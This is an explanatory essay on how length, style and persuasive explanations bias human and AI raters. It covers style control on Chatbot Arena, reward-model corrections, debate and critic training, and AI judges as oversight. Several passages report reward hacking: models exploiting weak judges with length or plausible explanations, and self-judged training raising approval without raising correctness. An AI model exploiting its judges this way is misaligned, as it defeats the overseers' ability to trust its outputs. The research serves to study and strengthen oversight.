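Adding raters does not solve the problem either. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that moderately reliable ratings required three or four people per item, but that raters strongly favoured whichever option came last. A larger group that hears or reads the options in the same order will share that bias. Selecting raters who agree with the researchers, as OpenAI did, has a similar weakness, because it favours people who share any preference the researchers have for a confident tone.

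A more direct check would be to slip in pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths. Under NVIDIA's tie-break, raters should choose the shorter answer, so each choice of the longer one would count as a failure of the instruction, even if the raters agreed with each other.

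## Removing length and style from the ratings afterwards

A single rater cannot tell how much an answer's length raised their rating of it, but an analyst with thousands of votes can estimate the advantage by comparing how often answers win when they are longer than the answer they were compared with and when they are shorter. The analyst can then subtract that advantage from the results, even if no rater was aware of it. It is harder to know how much of the advantage was a mistake, or what a model will learn from the corrected ratings.

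### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind the site, extended the formula to separate the appeal of an answer's style from the strength of the model that wrote it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the method, known as style control:

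P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + γ × Δstyle)

Here σ turns a score gap into a probability, as in the original formula. Each model has a strength θ, Δstyle is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ measures how strongly that difference affects the votes. A computer finds the values of θ and γ that best fit the votes, and the ranking uses only θ.

Suppose two models are equally strong, γ is 0.25, and one model's answers are longer, with a style gap of 2. The formula gives the longer answers σ(0.5), or 62% of the votes. An ordinary ranking would place that model higher, while style control attributes its extra votes to length and ranks the two models as equals.

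LMSYS controlled for length and for the number of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the total for the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The estimated values of γ depended on which features the formula included:

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
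| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS normalised the features without defining the unit. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, then between equally strong models an answer one unit longer would win 56% of votes, while one with one unit more lists would win 51%. Lists seem more than three times as influential when the formula leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Any other cue the formula leaves out can distort the estimates in the same way.

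Style control changed some rankings considerably:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The new rankings matched users' anecdotal impression that the site had ranked GPT-4o-mini too high and Claude too low. That is weak confirmation, because LMSYS had no independent measure of quality to compare the rankings with.

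In April 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, extended the method to emoji and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the formula accounted for which model wrote each answer and how it was formatted, tone had small coefficients (0.03 for very positive and −0.03 for neutral, compared with 0.24 for length). Emoji made almost no difference. Much of the raw advantage may therefore have come from enthusiastic models being better or writing longer answers.

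### A version of Llama 4 tuned for votes

Llama 4 showed that a developer can also tune a model to win votes. When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, its head of generative AI announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (Willison, *Llama 4*), which put it in second place (*Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*). Meta had made a different model available to download.

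LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautions that the score differences between models were often marginal. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the site did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental.

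The experimental version dropped in rank when LMArena controlled for style and tone, so presentation explains part of its success. But the main problem was that people had voted on a different model from the one developers could use, and even a perfect correction for style would not have solved that.

*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the April 2026 policy of Arena, as the company is now called. Arena lists a model before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed version is identical to the one it will release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results before choosing which to release. Choosing the variant with the most votes is a mild form of training on those votes, so it can favour whatever cues voters like.

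### Where Arena corrects votes now

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*, and anyone can inspect the code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package. But according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made an uncorrected ranking the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two more biases, which it had found in votes cast partway through a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The correction for position is easier to justify, because an answer is no better for being on the left if the site places models at random. But a model from the same company might really continue the conversation better, just as a longer answer might contain more.

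In the earlier paper *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues applied a similar regression to an automated benchmark, in which a language model rather than a person compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They estimated how strongly the judge favoured longer answers, then predicted how often each model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

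### Retraining a reward model on flawed copies

Correcting a leaderboard changes how people compare finished models, but developers have to correct the reward to change what a model learns. Some methods estimate how much of a reward model's score depends on length and subtract that part. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained reward models on examples in which only the worse answer had the cue.

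They first tested reward models on answers rewritten to add length, lists, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The language model then rewrote each answer again to remove the cue, so that both versions being compared were its rewrites. Four reward models and three language models used as judges preferred the version with the cue more than 60% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so a developer who replaced human raters with such judges could make sycophancy worse.

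Some of these biases appear in the human choices used for training, which favoured lists and, more weakly, jargon. But people liked jargon less when it was the only difference between two answers, so in the training data it may have accompanied expertise or other qualities that people value.

To stop reward models from rewarding the cue itself, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had it. They had GPT-4o add the cue to the answer that people had rejected, then trained the reward model to prefer the original winner to this altered loser. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but not for every cue:

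| Cue | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models favoured sycophancy less than people did and favoured lists about as much. The new pairs make overcorrection likely because the cue appears only in the losing answers, so the reward model can learn to penalise it rather than ignore it.

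Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The researchers did not use the retrained reward models to train a policy, so they could not see whether one trained on the corrected rewards would have behaved better.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy on a corrected reward and found that the correction caused new problems. They started with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a publicly available reward model. From each answer's reward they subtracted a penalty for length:

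corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained the model with no penalty (λ = 0) and with penalties of 4 and 8, repeating each run four times with different random seeds. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the results changed as follows:

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
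| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so ordinary RLHF does not explain their decline.

Removing one bias from a reward model pushes training towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. Length and confidence are linked because hedging takes words. When longer answers earn less reward, a model can shorten its answers by leaving out hedges, and the reward model may also score the result higher because it sounds more confident.

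The overconfidence may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. A shorter answer also leaves less room to work through a question, so the penalty may have removed some useful length. The penalty was also harsh. With λ at 8, it subtracted 0.08 points per token, which is four times β. By the formula for the ideal policy, that would make an answer 55 times less common for every extra token. Actual training stopped far short of that, but a milder penalty might still do less damage. The experiment shows that substitution can happen in a standard training run, but it used only one small model and one reward model, so it cannot show how common substitution is.

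Sycophancy did not change significantly in these runs, but a length penalty could encourage it in other circumstances, because disagreeing politely seems to take more words. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be at fault, and found that responses siding with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

### Why benchmark scores cannot certify a correction

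Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training produces new answers that may combine length, confidence and other qualities differently.

The formula for the ideal policy shows why this matters. Suppose that length and confidence follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers, and that the reward simply adds up points for each. If the developer removes the reward for length, the average confidence of the trained model changes by:

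change in confidence = −(reward removed per unit of length / β) × covariance of length and confidence

The covariance is negative if longer answers tend to be less confident. Suppose length and confidence are measured in standard deviations, the covariance is −0.3, and the reward removed equals β. Confidence then rises by 0.3 standard deviations. Confidence does not change if it is unrelated to length in the starting policy's answers, and it falls if longer answers are more confident. Two developers who start from different policies could therefore get opposite side effects from the same corrected reward model.

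Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality and to biases that the correction did not target:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then proved that no score from a fixed test set can reliably tell success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. The proof uses four starting policies and keeps everything else the same, including the test answers, the reward model and the correction. Every test score is therefore the same in all four cases, but training each policy leads to a different one of these four outcomes. Knowing the true quality of every test answer does not help, because the answers are the same in all four cases.

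This proof shows that the scores can mislead, but not how often they do. A test set that closely resembled the starting policy's own answers might be more informative. Lamparth and colleagues do cite evidence of a gap in practice, a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

Scores based only on ranking also don't show whether a correction has changed the scale of the rewards. For example, doubling every reward leaves the order of the answers, and therefore the ranking accuracy, unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β.

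### Checking the newly trained model

As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing what a policy writes after it has been optimised against the corrected reward. To optimise the policy, the developer can run a short round of training, or keep the highest-scoring of several answers, as Shapira and colleagues did. Comparing the results before and after the correction shows whether true quality improved and whether another bias changed. Lamparth and colleagues also advise using at least two starting policies from different model families, measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, and reporting any change in the scale of the rewards.

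Applying the best-of-several test to two published corrections exposed failures that the usual check had missed. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had run. On a set of maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction. Training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, so a bias that cancels out across prompts can still do harm. In one case, accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

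Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. These five include the two corrections they had re-tested, one of which came from a team that included Lamparth and Fein. Twelve reported that quality improved in the trained or selected outputs but did not measure enough of the other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure true quality in those outputs. None provided enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without side effects.

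Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena avoid part of the problem because both evaluate the answers of models that have already been trained. But a win rate does not show whether a model has stopped relying on long answers and started sounding more confident than it should, and voters may like the confidence.

The recommended test requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is easy to find for trivia but much harder to find for advice or research. It can also rule out substitution only among the biases that the developer measured, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge.

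### When length is worth something

All these corrections assume the developer knows which part of a cue's effect is bias. LMSYS concedes that its analysis cannot separate length from quality if the two are correlated. An answer that explains its reasoning will be longer and may also be better, and style control would then remove credit it deserved.

Correcting for loading time raises the same difficulty. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and how long each answer takes to load. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of comparisons, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from joint second to seventh. But extended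 thinking did help on difficult prompts, so some of the preference for slower answers may have been deserved.

Experiments that change only the cue can separate some of these effects. Bharadwaj's human judges did not, on average, prefer answers with the added cues, which suggests that part of the advantage of long answers on Chatbot Arena comes from their content. But this result may not apply to the Arena's voters, who, unlike the judges, are unpaid.

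Even a perfect experiment cannot show whether a preference is a mistake. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. They might value length at 0.5 points and make no error. They might not value length at all and overrate long answers by 0.5. Or they might dislike length, valuing it at −0.5, and overrate long answers by a full point. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more would not help to choose between them.

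Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Any behaviour is consistent with any set of preferences, given a suitable account of the person's errors. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations, such as that people always do what they want or always do the opposite, are about as simple as the truth.

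Any correction therefore needs an assumption that cannot come from the ratings themselves. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". It is reasonable to assume that raters made a mistake if they withdraw their approval once they learn that an answer is false. But most of Bar-Or Nirman's participants chose the false response even after the researchers told them it was false. A developer who corrected for that choice would be overruling the raters' preferences, perhaps with good reason, rather than fixing an error in their judgment.

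### Modelling the rater's mistakes

One way forward is to specify which errors people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and giving in to temptation. In one of its examples, a person heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An analyst who assumes that people always act on their considered preferences would conclude that this person prefers doughnuts. With the paper's model, the analyst could instead infer that the person preferred the café but gave in when the doughnuts were close. This inference depends on assuming the right errors, since someone who prefers doughnuts could take the same route.

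Lang and Forré apply a similar idea to AI oversight in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). A rater who approves a faulty program may have sound values but falsely believe that the program works. If the developer knows what the rater believed, the developer can treat the approval as evidence that the rater values working programs, not that this program is good. Some ambiguity can remain when two behaviours look the same to the rater. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might substitute for an exact account of the rater's beliefs, but they have not shown that this works in practice.

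Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two broad options for handling biased raters. A developer can avoid situations where raters are strongly biased, for instance by redesigning the task, or can model the bias and invert it to recover what the ratings should have been. Style control is a simple example of the second option that models the bias as a single number for each cue.

Working backwards from approval rates to accuracy is least reliable where the bias is strongest. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If they approve 55% of a model's answers overall, a developer can work out that half the answers are right, and an error of one percentage point in the approval rate changes that estimate by only 1.4 points. Now suppose the wrong answers are so persuasive that raters approve 65% of them, along with 70% of the right ones. Overall approval can then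 range only from 65%, if every answer is wrong, to 70%, if every answer is right, and the same one-point error changes the estimate by 20 points. Collecting more ratings would not help if the developer had misjudged the bias, for example if raters actually approved 67% of wrong answers.

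## Changing the rater's task: critics, debate, sources and checks

A developer can redesign the task so that the verdict depends less on the rater's impression, instead of correcting ratings afterwards. The rater might answer the question first, check sources or read a critic's objections. A polished answer would still seem good, but the rater would have other evidence to judge it by, like someone who measures the lines in a visual illusion. The redesign succeeds only if a wrong answer can no longer win by being fluent, warm or confident.

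### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested which features of an answer lead people to rely on it when it is wrong. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with a response from a fictional model called Theta. The response was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and three clickable sources. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the response justified its answer.

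| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Justification rating, right | Justification rating, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

(People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

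Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and people rated explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation reversed most of that drop. People also rated the justification for a wrong answer with an explanation and sources higher than that for a right answer with sources alone, so a developer who trained on these ratings would still reward the explanation.

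Of the 308 people who had sources, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The people who opened a source may simply have been more careful.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. An interface could highlight contradictions, but that would not help with wrong answers whose explanations are consistent, and Wen and colleagues' reading model contradicted itself less after training.

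### Checking each claim and evening out the style

Raters could also split an answer into claims and check them one by one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the reliability of such checks by how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a check lets a false claim through at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks would let through fewer than 3% of false claims. But if the rater checks each time by asking whether the claim sounds right, the checks are not independent, and the second and third add little.

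This remedy depends on how much effort checking takes. In five studies with 731 people reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking them took less work than solving the problem. Checking claims should therefore work best when each claim is quick to look up or test.

Another option is to have a model rewrite both answers in the same plain style before the rater compares them. This would remove most differences in warmth and polish, but it could also remove justified expressions of doubt, which help people judge an answer, and the rewriting model might add or correct mistakes. More importantly, a wrong answer can persuade even in plain prose. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that plain explanations misled AI judges about as much as explanations written with persuasion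 techniques. If people respond similarly, a shared style would remove the advantage of a warm tone but not that of a plausible argument.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Raters who form their own view first have something to compare the model's answer with. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it. Some designs showed the suggestion immediately. Others encouraged people to think first by having them make an initial decision, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

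When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% of the time with those that made them think. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but it was 49% among people with no AI. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of design (56% and 57%).

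The waiting design added half a minute to every question, which would be a large increase for annotators who spend two or three minutes on a comparison. People also found the designs that made them think to be more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its rating interface based on raters' preferences could easily choose badly.

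The approach does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. Thinking first also gives little protection to raters who cannot work out the answer, because they must still choose between their own guess and a much better-written alternative.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

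Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people internet access and about 20 minutes to research each question, and found that the research often made them more confident that the AI's mistakes were correct.

They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For each question, participants went through these steps:

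1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate.
3. They researched the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half the participants also received six research suggestions for each question, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer. The suggestions made no significant difference. Participants who had them got 73% of the questions right, those who didn't got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with suggestions did slightly worse.

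Research helped somewhat, because people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But their average confidence in its wrong answers still rose when they read them, and rose again after the research. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Finding no objection is strong evidence for an answer only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a beginner's search finds nothing against 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Finding nothing should then raise confidence in an answer only from 75% to 77%. In the study, experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the twelve questions it got wrong were likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer.

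An earlier experiment by the same team also found no benefit. GPT-3.5 answered 75% of questions correctly by itself. People who could talk to it got 69% right, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73%. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, on subjects that participants knew little about.

### Why deferring when unsure stops working

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts. On factual questions, people were right most often when they had not questioned the chatbot at all, and mistakes were more common in longer conversations. Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, so the conversations themselves may not have caused the mistakes. But the pattern suggests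 that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

An invented example shows why this strategy looks like oversight at first. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and a chatbot is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. The person answers the questions they know and accepts the chatbot's answers to the rest, of which 60% are right. Together they score 72%, compared with 60% for the chatbot alone.

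Now suppose a better chatbot correctly answers every question the person can answer and 80% of the rest. It scores 86% alone, and so does the pair. The chatbot makes mistakes only on questions where the person defers to it, so the person accepts every confident wrong answer, even though the pair's accuracy has gone up. This is why Recchia and colleagues argue that any method of oversight should have to do better than simply accepting the model's answer.

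### How critics and debates work

People could catch more mistakes if another model pointed them out. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early example: it wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code to help human raters find bugs. Debate goes further by giving each side an advocate:

1. Two copies of a model receive opposing answers to a question.
2. Each argues for its answer and responds to the other's arguments over a fixed number of rounds.
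3. A judge, who may know much less than the models, reads the debate and picks an answer.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner earns the reward.

Debate rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The research reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave this idea mixed support. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

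A more skilled advisor can make judges less accurate when only one side speaks. The extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) describes earlier research in which this happened because judges agreed more often with stronger advisors.

Two recent experiments compared debate with a single advisor. The human judges gave their own answer first, and the advisor argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half their judges started with a false belief about the topic.

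| | Right before any help | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single advisor | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single advisor | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved on unassisted judgment in both experiments, but the single advisor did not. In Rahman's results, people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one about half the time when a single advisor argued for it.

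The judges in Carro's experiment started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so their improvement is less impressive than it looks. With only about 90 judges, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

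A real chatbot is also right much more often than these single advisors. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than showing them a leading model's answer.

### Rhetoric in a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested whether style can still sway a judge who hears both sides. In the study, 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the real culprit and another an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be wordier, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or put particular information first.

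Averaged across right and wrong sides, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that received it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The usual effect of rhetoric may be smaller, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one AI model. The wordier arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have come from content.

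In this experiment only one side had the rhetorical advantage. If both debaters are equally skilled, their rhetoric may largely cancel out, which could explain why more persuasive debaters helped in Khan's study. The risk is greatest when a wrong answer is easier to argue for than the right one.

People who could later identify which side had used the manipulative style had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have helped them discount it. But Liu and colleagues asked about it only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

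Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Randomising the order would stop it from consistently favouring one side, but the order could still sway each judge.

### Training a model against a critic

A critic used in training also has to stay effective while the model learns to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The Google model wrote a solution and then, in a separate role, a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique.

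Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the solutions earned more and more reward. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near it for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

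The critic could also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain. A critic therefore makes it harder for a polished wrong solution to win, but a critic with no word limit may also defeat a correct solution by writing at length. The judge was an AI, so the experiment does not show whether human judges would do as well.

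### Replacing human raters with AI judges

AI judges are cheap and don't tire, but they share several human biases. They can favour longer or flattering answers, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores influence their ratings. Explanations also sway them. Cai and colleagues showed 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 29.7% of the same answers with a plain explanation.

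The judges also rejected fewer right answers when the answers came with explanations, so their ability to tell right from wrong did not clearly change. The effect is therefore likely to do more damage when a judge passes or fails answers one at a time than when it compares two answers that both have explanations. Telling the judges to be conservative helped on average, but it raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point. Warnings seem to affect AI judges as unpredictably as they affect people.

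More capable judges can sometimes use an explanation to find mistakes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had AI judges assess factual answers, only 23% of which were right. When the judges also saw the reasoning behind the answers, Qwen3-8B, a small model, went from accepting 58% of them to accepting 88%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 43% to 19%. But even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from a more capable model.

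Training can exploit these weaknesses. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems, in a format that limited its reasoning. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Adding judges from other companies did not solve the problem. A panel of three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three judges had to agree. *SLMJury* (2026) similarly found that the best panel of three judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

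Making the judge answer first worked much better. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to work through the problem with the proposed answer in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first and accept only a match. However well a wrong answer was written, it could then pass only if the judge had reached the same wrong answer.

Requiring an AI judge to write its own answer before rating others can prevent errors, but it can add to them when the judge's answer is wrong. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, repeatedly selected the programs that scored best on a combination of simple tests and an AI judge's rating. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in the first run and 93 of 96 in the second scored well but failed hidden tests. None did when the judge had to write its own program first. On another task,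 the judge's own program was wrong, and writing it first raised the number of faulty programs that scored well from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other.

Gozel's study covered only four small tasks, but it suggests a precaution that takes little work: testing whether the judge can solve a sample of the problems before relying on it. Gozel checked 24 ready-made judge configurations, and none required the judge to answer the problem before judging. The method also needs answers that a judge can match, which rules out most essays and advice.

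### Where an objective check exists

An answer key for maths problems or a set of tests for a program gives no credit for tone or length. A fluent wrong answer can still win if the check is incomplete. In Gozel's first task, the faulty programs gave the same results as a correct one on every simple test. The AI judge described what the faulty line in one of them did and cited that line as a reason for full marks. Hidden tests exposed the fault, but they would stop being independent if the developer used them to select programs.

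A check on the final answer also doesn't cover the rest of the response. A maths solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a program can pass its tests and still be hard to read. If the reasoning or the readability matters, someone has to judge it.

Many tasks have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues cite summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing competing values. Developers can still automate part of the checking, such as confirming that every quotation in a summary appears in the original document. But a summary can quote accurately and still leave out a passage that contradicts it, and a rater who has not read the document may find the summary convincing.
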